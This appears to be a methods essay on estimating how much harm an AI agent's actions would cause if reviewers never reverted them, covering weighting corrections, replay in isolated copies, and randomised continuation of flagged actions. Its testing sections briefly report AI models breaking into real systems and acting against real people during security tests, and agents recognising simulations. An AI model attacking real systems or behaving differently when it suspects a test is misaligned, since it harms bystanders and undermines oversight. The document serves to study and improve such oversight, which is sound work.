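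Overall error also counts overestimates and underestimates of harm equally. A company deciding whether to remove oversight may care much more about underestimates, and capping the weights makes those more likely whenever the heavily weighted actions are the dangerous ones.

Matsouaka and Zhou (2020), in *Causal inference in absence of positivity*, warn that the choice of cap is arbitrary and leaves room for cherry-picking. The analyst should choose the cap before seeing the outcomes and report the estimate at several caps. In the example, raising the cap from 10 to 20 doubles the group's average contribution to 1.2 points. If the estimate keeps rising with the cap, it depends on the actions whose weights are being capped.

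Many analysts set the cap at a percentile of the weights. Here that would remove the correction for the top-scoring group, because the 95th and 99th percentiles are both 1.11 and each survivor would count as little more than one action. Nonomiya's balance measure detects this problem if the analyst computes it with the capped weights. Even with the cap of 10, top-scoring actions make up only 2.2% of the total weight instead of 10%, and the balance moves from zero to −0.26.

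Simulations support mild capping in some circumstances. Spreafico adapted two published simulations of patients whose treatment depends on their changing health, and made some of the sickest patients certain to receive treatment. A patient who remains untreated is comparable to an agent's action that remains in place. Spreafico varied the share of patients who could either receive treatment or go without it, tested samples of 50 to 1,000 patients, and generated 1,000 datasets for each scenario.

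In the first simulation, based on HIV treatment, the estimated survival curves for 1,000 patients were close to the truth when both options remained available to 80% of patients. Capping the weights at their 1st and 99th percentiles kept the curves close to the truth when that share fell to 50%. Capping at the 5th and 95th percentiles, or more tightly, made the curves worse even when violations were mild. Under the most severe violations, patients who were never treated appeared to survive longer than those who were always treated, the reverse of the truth. Any capping exaggerated this reversal. Larger samples reduced the errors from having few patients, but the errors from the violations persisted.

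Spreafico concludes that the mildest cap generally helped when both options were available to 30% or 50% of patients, and that leaving the weights uncapped was better at 80% or more. These percentages can't be applied directly to agents, because the weights corrected for who received treatment, but the warning about tight caps likely applies to agents too.

*On Flexible Inverse Probability of Treatment and Intensity Weighting* is more favourable to capping. Its simulations combined weights for who received treatment with weights for how often researchers observed each person. Capping reduced bias when the treatment weights caused the extremes, but gave no improvement when the observation process caused them. Capping at the 95th percentile rarely did much harm, so the paper recommends it when weights are extreme.

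That advice was safe in the paper's real example, a study of drinking water and malaria among 287 Ugandan children. Capping the weights at the 95th percentile reduced the largest from 13.2 to 3.8, but the odds ratio for malaria only moved from 1.53 to 1.51. A working suspicion score puts the largest weights on the actions most likely to cause harm, so capping is likely to change a company's estimate much more.

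### Stabilised weights

An ordinary censoring weight has 1 as its numerator. A stabilised weight has a probability there instead, usually the share of all actions still retained at that time:

SW(t) = g(t) / K(t)

In the example, this reduces the survivors' weights from 50 to 40.6 and the other weights from 1.11 to 0.90, but each survivor still counts 45 times as much as an ordinary action. When the analyst divides by the total weight, the numerator cancels, so the estimate is unchanged. The effective sample size is still 167.

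Nonomiya points out that such a numerator only rescales the weights unless the analyst also caps them. A cap of 10 on the stabilised weights is equivalent to a cap of 12.3 on the original ones, so analysts should report which weights they capped.

Stabilisation can change an estimate that combines information from different times, such as a hazard ratio. A hazard is the rate of new events among those who have not yet had one, and a hazard ratio compares this rate between two groups. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* (Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented trial in which patients attend two monthly visits. The treatment halves the event rate in the first month and has no effect in the second.

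| Group, if nobody departs from treatment | Events in month 1 | Patient-months in month 1 | Events in month 2 | Patient-months in month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 320 | 800 | 120 | 480 |
| New treatment | 160 | 800 | 160 | 640 |

The analysis wrongly assumes that each group has one constant rate. This gives 440/1,280, or 0.344 events per month, for the control group and 320/1,440, or 0.222, for the treated group. The hazard ratio is 0.646.

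Suppose half the remaining control patients deviate from their treatment between the visits, for reasons unrelated to risk. The second month then contributes only 60 events and 240 patient-months. An unstabilised weight of 2 restores the original 120 events and 480 patient-months, and the ratio is again 0.646. The stabilised weight is 1, because its numerator and denominator are both one half, so the second month still contributes only 60 events and 240 patient-months. The control rate becomes 380/1,040, or 0.365, and the ratio falls to 0.608.

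The stabilised estimate exaggerates the benefit because it underweights the month in which the treatment had no effect. A model that allowed a separate ratio for each month would avoid the problem, since the weights would cancel within each month. A company comparing two versions of an agent could make the same mistake. If the new version causes fewer early harms but just as many late ones, and engineers revert many of the old version's actions after the first week, stabilised weights could make the upgrade look better than it is.

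Xuan and colleagues later simulated 144 scenarios based on the HIV trial from their 2024 study. They varied how many participants departed from treatment, whether this happened in one group or both, and how the treatment effect changed over time. In some scenarios, participants were certain to depart once their measurements reached a set level. Each simulated trial had 500 or 1,000 participants.

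Stabilising for time alone usually reduced the standard error slightly. Including patients' characteristics at the start of the trial in the numerator reduced it more, by up to 20% when departures were common in both groups and there were only 500 participants. But this numerator also brings back the link between those characteristics and departure, so the outcome model must adjust for them, and the analyst must then average its predictions to recover a risk for the whole population.

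When the outcome model wrongly assumed a constant treatment effect, stabilised weights gave more bias than unstabilised ones, although the overall errors were similar. Stabilisation can make a model more precise, but it cannot replace the data from missing participants. When a rule made some departures certain, all three kinds of weights gave clearly biased estimates.

Xuan and colleagues recommend stabilised weights when analysts are confident in the outcome model, and suggest unstabilised weights otherwise. They also found that earlier reports often used the term "stabilised" without specifying the numerator. Choosing between stabilised and unstabilised weights does not change the estimate of a single agent's harm rate by day 60 if the analyst uses the weighted product-limit estimator.

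### Changing the question

Overlap weights give the most influence to cases that could have gone either way. Applied to retention, they give each surviving action a weight of 1 − K, and the weighted average estimates:

Σ K(1 − K) × risk / Σ K(1 − K), with both sums over all the original actions

The factor K(1 − K) is largest when K is one half and zero when K is 0 or 1. *Longitudinal weighted and trimmed treatment effects with flip interventions* (2025) notes that averages weighted this way can be estimated even when positivity fails, because the cases where it fails get no weight. But it adds that existing methods for treatments that change over time generally assume positivity, so extending overlap weights to reversions spread over many weeks is not routine.

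In the example, the top-scoring actions make up 10% of the original actions but only 2.4% after overlap weighting. The average estimate is 2.9%, which is valid for actions on which engineers might have disagreed, but few companies will want an estimate for only those actions.

Matsouaka and Zhou favour overlap weights, and two close relatives, when positivity is moderately or severely violated. The argument is persuasive in medicine. Doctors are unsure which treatment is best for patients in the overlap, so a comparison is most useful for those patients. A treatment's effect may be irrelevant for patients who would never receive it. Their example is a study of breastfeeding that includes mothers who cannot breastfeed.

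The argument is weaker for agents. If a company removes its reviewers, actions that they always reverted will stay in place. A method that ignores the risk of these actions leaves out the main consequence of removing the reviewers.

Restriction is easier to explain. The analyst selects the kinds of actions with an adequate chance of staying and reports the risk for those alone:

Pr[Y(r=0) = 1 | K ≥ ε]

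Matsouaka and Zhou describe a common rule that discards cases whose probability of treatment is below 0.1 or above 0.9. For retention, only the lower limit matters, since an action that is almost certain to be retained gets a weight close to 1. With ε at 0.1, the rule discards all 100 top-scoring actions in the example, and the estimate for the remaining 900 is 2.2%. The report should state that this estimate excludes the most suspicious tenth of the agent's actions.

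A company that intends to keep reverting every top-scoring action may find it more useful in practice to estimate the risk if it kept that rule but stopped all other reversions. If the rollbacks prevent the harm, that risk is 20 harms among 1,000 actions, or 2.0%. The data support this estimate without any weight above 1.11. Petersen and colleagues list modifying the intervention in this way among the possible responses to poor positivity. The 2.0% would no longer apply if the company raised its threshold.

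A shorter follow-up can also help if reversions are spread out. Suppose engineers reverted the top-scoring actions at a constant daily rate that left 2% of them on day 60. About 40% would remain on day 14 and 14% on day 30, so the largest weights would be 2.5 and 7.1, respectively. Chen and colleagues show that the weighted product-limit estimator requires positivity only up to the time of the estimate. In Spreafico's second simulation, errors grew at later time points.

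A shorter follow-up covers only harm that appears early, so it would leave out incidents like the Medicare breach. It also doesn't reduce the weights if engineers make nearly all their reversions on day one. The analyst can report the 14-day and 30-day risks alongside the less certain 60-day figure, but shouldn't assume that harm stops appearing when the reliable estimates end.

### Adding an outcome model

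An augmented estimator combines the censoring weights with a model that predicts each action's risk of harm from its logged history. Let m(L) be that prediction, with D, K and Y as before. When all reversions happen on day one, the estimate is the average over all actions of:

m(L) + (D / K) × (Y − m(L))

The first term predicts the risk of every action, including the reverted ones. The second uses the retained actions to correct these predictions. If the retained actions cause more harm than the model predicted, the weighted difference raises the estimate.

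Such estimators are called doubly robust because, given censoring at random and positivity, they give the right answer in large samples if either model is right. The earlier example with a 6.0% risk illustrates this, using a wrong retention model that gives every action the same 77% chance of staying and a wrong outcome model that gives every action the same 3.6% risk.

| Retention model (all numbers invented) | Outcome model | Augmented estimate |
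|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 6.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 6.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 6.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3.6% |

This protection is worth having when the weights are moderate. It takes more work when reversions are spread over time, because the outcome model must then predict the remaining risk from the history at each point where an action could be reverted. There may also be too few delayed harms to fit a detailed model.

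Double robustness doesn't solve the problem of the two survivors, even when the outcome model is correct. Suppose the model correctly gives each top-scoring action a 30% risk, so the first term is 30 harms for the 100 actions. Each harmless survivor then changes the total by 50 × (0 − 0.3), or −15, and each harmful one by 50 × (1 − 0.3), or +35. The group's total is therefore 0, 50 or 100 harms, which adds 0, 5 or 10 points to the estimate, as before.

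Augmentation can remove noise from chance variation in how many actions survive, or from differences in risk that the features predict, but not the uncertainty about whether the few survivors will cause harm. *A nonparametric super-efficient estimator of the average treatment effect* (2019) also warns that two standard doubly robust estimators can behave erratically when some estimated probabilities are very small.

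If engineers revert every top-scoring action, the second term has no survivors to use, and the group's contribution comes entirely from the outcome model, which was fitted only to actions with lower scores. If the model extends the trend and predicts a 12% risk, the group adds 1.2 points instead of 3, and the overall estimate is 3.2%. Analysts can't detect this mistake from the log. Some will still prefer using the model's prediction to leaving out the group, but they should describe the result as an extrapolation and show how it changes with other plausible predictions.

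An outcome model cannot recover an unlogged signal either. In the earlier example with the deleted warning sign, the model would learn only the 8% risk of the high-scoring actions that reviewers kept. The augmented estimate would be 3.6%, the same as with weights alone, instead of the true 6.0%. The weights and the outcome model are estimated from the same incomplete record, so a missing signal can make both wrong.

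## Testing the correction against actions whose outcomes are known

In the example with the deleted warning sign, weighting on the suspicion score gives an estimated risk of 3.6%, but the true risk without reversion is 6.0%. The 95% confidence interval, about 1.8% to 5.4%, excludes the true value. To find an error like this, the analyst needs some known outcomes to compare with the weights' predictions. The company can leave some outcomes it already has out of the estimation, replay reverted actions in a copy of the system, or let some actions continue instead of reverting them. Each method is harder than the one before but gives a better test.

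### Deleting outcomes on purpose

The easiest test uses only the actions that stayed in place until day 60. The analyst knows how all of them turned out, so can calculate the true risk in this group. The analyst then deletes some of the outcomes at random, using the probabilities from the fitted reversion model, and runs the whole correction on what is left. If the method works, it should recover the known risk.

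In the example, 770 actions stayed in place, and 22 of them (2.9%) caused harm. Under the model, people keep 90% of low-scoring actions and 25% of high-scoring ones.

| Suspicion score (all numbers invented) | Actions with known outcomes | Harms | Actions left after deletion, on average | Harms left | Weight | Weighted harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 720 | 18 | 648 | 16.2 | 1.11 | 18 |
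| High | 50 | 4 | 12.5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| All | 770 | 22 | 660.5 | 17.2 | | 22 |

After the deletions, the unweighted estimate averages 2.6% and the weighted one 2.9%, so the correction passes. The analyst should repeat this perhaps 1,000 times, refitting the retention model each time. Individual runs will miss the known risk by about half a percentage point, and in nearly a third of them the deletion will remove all four high-scoring harms. A mistake in the code, such as an extra weekly factor in the weights, would keep the average wrong however many runs the analyst adds.

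In statistics, a plasmode simulation is one built partly from real records. *Targeted learning* (2022) used the records of a real trial this way, drawing 1,000 datasets for each of three studies and making 5%, 15% or 25% of the outcomes informatively missing.

The analyst has to draw a new random set of outcomes to delete in every run. Shaw, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *A cautionary note for plasmode simulation studies*, compared two ways of simulating treatment studies. One kept each patient's real treatment and simulated only the outcome. The other also simulated a new treatment each time. With the first, each patient always has the same treatment, so positivity fails in the simulation even if it held in the original data. In a scenario with a numerical outcome, this made the percentage bias of a correct weighting method look at least ten times as large as it did with the second. An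 analyst who deletes the same actions' outcomes in every run could likewise reject a method that works.

Passing this test is very little evidence that the correction works for the real reversions. The artificial deletions depend only on the score, so censoring at random holds by construction. In this example the correction passes, yet its estimate for all 1,000 actions is 2.4 points too low. The complete cases are also a selected group, since only 5 of the 770 have the warning sign, compared with 100 of the original 1,000. A harder test deletes outcomes partly according to a logged feature and hides that feature from the retention model, much as Jung and colleagues did with bail records. This shows how far off the estimate would be if the model were missing a signal of that strength, but not whether it is missing one.

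### Replaying reverted actions in a copy of the system

To learn something about the reverted actions themselves, the company can restore an isolated copy of the system as it was before the agent acted, apply the recorded change, run the copy with realistic traffic and watch for harm.

The test should replay the recorded change rather than ask the agent to repeat the task, because a second attempt may go differently. Anthropic saw this when it investigated incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. One model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. When researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most runs. Such reruns measure what an agent tends to do, but the risk without reversion depends on the changes it actually made.

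A replay will miss some harms and raise some false alarms. The company can estimate both error rates by also replaying actions that stayed in place, and then correct for them:

risk = (share that fail the replay − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the replay detects 70% of harmful changes and wrongly fails 2% of harmless ones. Of the 150 reverted high-scoring actions, 36 would have caused harm, so about 18.3% fail the replay. The formula gives (18.3 − 2) / (70 − 2), or 24%, which is correct. But if reviewers reverted some actions because of dangers the replay can't reproduce, it might detect only 40% of the harms among reverted actions. Then 11.1% fail, and the formula, which still assumes 70% detection, gives 13%. This lowers the overall estimate from 6.0%, the correct figure, to 4.4%. The detection rate is also uncertain, since the company has only 22 known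 harms to estimate it from.

An isolated copy can miss harms that involve outside services. It can't charge a real card or send a real email, so somebody has to write a stand-in for each service, and the stand-in will behave as its programmer expects. The copy can also miss harms that develop slowly. Moving the clock forward will reveal a certificate that expires on day 40, but it won't reproduce two months of customers coming to rely on a faulty report.

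Real users are also missing, but simulated ones can partly replace them. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built simulated developers from recorded coding sessions. A language model extracts what the developer wanted and what made them object, then uses this to reply to a new agent. Unlike a script of the old messages, it can respond to an agent that behaves differently. The results are encouraging. Replayed agents that avoided the actions the real developer had objected to beat agents that repeated them on 52 tasks and lost on 23.

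The simulated replies were only moderately realistic. An AI judge scored their similarity to the real ones at 53 out of 100 for single replies and 45 for three in a row, and a sixty-day replay would need many more than three. When 16 developers read simulations of themselves, they marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them and 13% as not like them. Kim and colleagues left out sessions that needed outside services. They also designed each simulated developer to make only requests the real developer had made and to ignore anything the real developer never reacted to, but in 52% of the replays they checked, the simulated developer asked for extra work anyway. Depending on recorded reactions seriously limits the method for delayed harm, because after a reversion there is no record of how anyone would have reacted to the damage. Many of the people who would notice the damage are customers,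 and there are no records of customers talking to the agent.

If the reverted action was to start another agent, that agent may also notice that it is in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions being simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how well its own simulated results apply to the real world. These positions are compatible because a replay can show that an agent can do damage without showing how often it would do so in the live system.

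The test environment's isolation needs checking before anyone replays a dangerous action. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models had acted against real people during its security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in 9 of 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which was then its standard practice. In other incidents, which Anthropic investigated itself, the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

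### Letting some actions continue at random

The strongest test is to leave in place a random sample of the actions that people want to revert. Once an engineer marks an action for reversion, software leaves it in place with a known probability, somewhere its harm can be contained. The company then follows the action until day 60.

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk, Manapat describes how the payments company Stripe let through some card payments that its fraud model would have blocked, so that it could observe their outcomes. Fraud is also a delayed harm, because cardholders can take weeks or months to dispute a payment, and Stripe allowed 60 days for disputes to arrive. In the simplest version, Stripe lets through 5% of the payments it would have blocked and counts each one as 20. For every payment, the software logs the score, the probability of letting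 it through, the original decision and the action taken.

Let S be 1 if the lottery lets a marked action continue, and let π be the probability of that. As before, R is 1 if people decided to revert the action, and L is its logged history. The lottery guarantees two things:

Y(r=0) ⊥ S | L, R = 1

π > 0 for every action in the lottery

The first condition, censoring at random, now holds by design, because a random number can't depend on a hallway conversation or a deleted remark in the agent's reasoning. The second is positivity. Engineers can still choose which actions to revert for unlogged reasons, because the continued actions are a fair sample of the ones they chose. Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Double sampling for informatively missing data*, prove that two conditions of this kind are enough to recover the true value even when the original gaps in the data depend on the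 missing outcomes.

In the example, reviewers decide to revert 150 high-scoring actions, but the company lets 50 of them continue. The high-scoring actions that reviewers kept have an 8% risk of harm, so under censoring at random about 4 of the 50 should cause harm. The true risk among the actions that reviewers decided to revert is 24%, so on average 12 of the 50 cause harm.

| Group (all numbers invented) | Actions | Followed to day 60 | Weight | Harms seen | Weighted harms |
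|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring | 800 | 720 | 1.11 | 18 | 20 |
| High-scoring, kept by reviewers | 50 | 50 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| High-scoring, marked for reversion | 150 | 50 | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| All | 1,000 | 820 | | 34 | 60 |

The estimate is now 6.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.9% to 8.1%. The actions that reviewers kept have a weight of 1 instead of 4 because they no longer represent the ones that reviewers rejected. The standard error is 1.06 points, compared with about 2.2 if the company had logged the warning sign and relied on the five surviving actions that had it. The 80 reverted low-scoring actions were not in the lottery, so the estimate still assumes censoring at random for them.

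The difference between 12 and the predicted 4 is a less decisive test of censoring at random than it looks. The prediction is based on only 4 harms among 50 kept actions, and a difference this large between two groups of 50 would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The revised estimate doesn't depend on whether censoring was at random, because it uses the random sample directly.

Pooling the new outcomes with the old ones would give 34 harms among 820 actions, or 4.1%. Refitting the score-based weights to the pooled data would give 5.2%. Both estimates are too low because the dangerous reverted actions are still underrepresented. Yiannoutsos, An and colleagues (2008), in *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts*, found the same problem at HIV clinics in Kenya. Of 3,624 patients who had dropped out, staff looked for 1,143 and found out what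 had happened to 621. The estimated one-year mortality was 1.7% from routine records and 2.8% with the newly discovered deaths added. Weighting those deaths properly raised the estimate to between 9% and 10%.

Basing the weight on the share of marked actions that actually continued also makes the estimate more precise. If each marked action has an independent one-in-three chance of continuing, the number that continue will vary around 50. A fixed weight of 3 gives a standard error of 1.14 points, while a weight based on the actual share gives 1.06. *Targeted maximum likelihood estimation for longitudinal two-stage designs with outcome subsampling* (Landsiedel, Petersen and van der Laan, 2026) found that estimating known sampling probabilities, with a further adjustment, cut the variance by up to 36% in simulated studies of patients lost to follow-up. Methods that also used patients' histories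 did better still, but with flexible models the usual 95% intervals contained the truth as little as 76% of the time, a problem that cross-fitting fixed.

### Where a lottery can go wrong

A lottery works only if people accept its results. If engineers quietly remove the continued actions that worry them most, unlogged signals again affect which actions remain. Studies that trace patients have a similar weakness when some patients can't be found. Kiragga, Castelnuovo and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of Methods for Correction of Mortality Estimates for Loss to Follow-Up*, checked a corrected estimate from a Ugandan HIV clinic against a research group at the same clinic with almost complete follow-up. One-year mortality was 5.5% uncorrected and 11.2% corrected, compared with 15.6% in the research group. By year three the corrected figure was 18.5%, close to the research group's 19.0%.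 Staff had failed to locate 230 of the 406 patients they looked for, which may explain some of the first-year gap, but the research patients were also sicker at the start, so the two groups aren't fully comparable.

Related actions should share one lottery draw. Manapat points out that a fraudster may try the same card ten times, so the lottery should let through the whole payment session or none of it. For agents, this means drawing once for all the changes in a session or a rollback.

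Containment can also change the outcome, in which case the measured risk applies to the contained version of the action. For example, if the company releases a marked change to 1% of its customers, a fault that appears only under heavy traffic will stay hidden.

The main objection to a lottery is that it causes harm. The clinic staff in Kenya and Uganda were finding out about deaths that had already happened, and a company can likewise pick abandoned actions at random and check what became of them. But in the example, letting marked actions continue causes 12 harms that the reviewers would have prevented. This may be tolerable when the harm is a failed job on a staging server or a payment that the company can refund. It isn't acceptable when a live action could expose patients' records or break into someone else's system, because the people at risk have not agreed to take part. Those actions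 have to stay out of the lottery, so the estimate doesn't cover them. If 10 of the 1,000 actions are too dangerous to continue, they add one percentage point of uncertainty that weighting can't remove.

In credit scoring, loans approved at random have exposed failed corrections. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used data from a lender that approved 1,967 small loans at random. Of these, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans it approved in the normal way. The researchers tried to predict how well a credit-scoring model would perform on the random sample, using only the normally approved loans. Weighting those loans based on their recorded features improved two measures of accuracy and worsened two others, so overall it was no better than ignoring the rejected applicants.

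### How many actions a lottery needs

The precision of the result depends mostly on the number of harms it produces. If p is the risk among the marked actions and m is the number that continue, the standard error as a fraction of p is:

√((1 − p) / (m × p))

With 50 actions and a 24% risk, this is about 25%. Rarer harms need far more actions.

| Risk among marked actions (all numbers invented) | Actions needed for a 95% chance of at least one harm | Actions needed to match the example's 25% |
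|---|---|---|
| 24% | 11 | 50 |
| 2.4% | 124 | about 640 |
| 0.24% | 1,247 | about 6,560 |

If the company continues 50 marked actions out of every 1,000 that the agent takes, the agent would have to take nearly 13,000 actions for the middle row and more than 130,000 for the last. By then the company will probably have replaced the agent and the monitor. Even if none of the m actions in the lottery causes harm, the company can still put an upper limit of roughly 3/m on the risk, so 300 harmless actions would rule out a risk much above 1%.

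The company also has to decide which scores to sample most. Manapat recommends letting through many payments near the blocking threshold and very few at the top, because Stripe was most uncertain near the threshold and letting through near-certain fraud loses money. This works well for choosing a threshold but poorly for estimating total harm. If Stripe let through one in 10,000 of the top-scoring payments, each one let through would get a weight of 10,000. Stripe's first charts jumped whenever a payment with such a large weight entered or left the 90-day window. If all harms are about equally large, the company gets the most precise total for a fixed budget of expected harm by giving marked actions at every score nearly the same chance of continuing. High-scoring actions use more of that budget, but their outcomes are also more informative.

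The outcomes of the continued actions could also be used to update the monitor, which may help to justify letting those actions continue. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose exempting part of a population from interventions guided by a risk score, so that the outcomes can be used to update the score without bias. They prove that total costs can then grow with only the two-thirds power of the population, or about a hundredfold when the population grows a thousandfold.

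### What to ask of a reported estimate

A company that publishes a corrected harm rate should give readers enough information to judge it. For the example with the deleted warning sign, the report would contain the following.

| Item | Entry for the example (all numbers invented) |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Risk of visible harm within 60 days of the agent's action if nobody could revert it |
| Causes of censoring | 230 of 1,000 actions reverted on day one, none abandoned |
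| Features used | Suspicion score from before the decision; reviewers also read the agent's reasoning, which the company has deleted |
| Weights | Largest 4, total 1,000, effective sample size 592; 18 harms seen among low-scoring actions and 4 among high-scoring ones |
| Unweighted result | 2.9% |
| Weighted result | 3.6% (1.8% to 5.4%) |
| Sensitivity range | 3.0% to 8.4% if the reverted high-scoring actions were between half and five times as risky as those kept |
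| Test outcome | 12 harms among 50 randomly continued actions, when censoring at random predicted 4; revised estimate 6.0% (3.9% to 8.1%) |

If the company ran no test, or only the deletion test, it should say so in the last row. It should also list there any kinds of action that were too dangerous for the lottery. Some companies will refuse to publish this much, but they should at least publish the number of actions, the number reverted or abandoned, and the number of harms seen, so that readers can work out the widest possible range.
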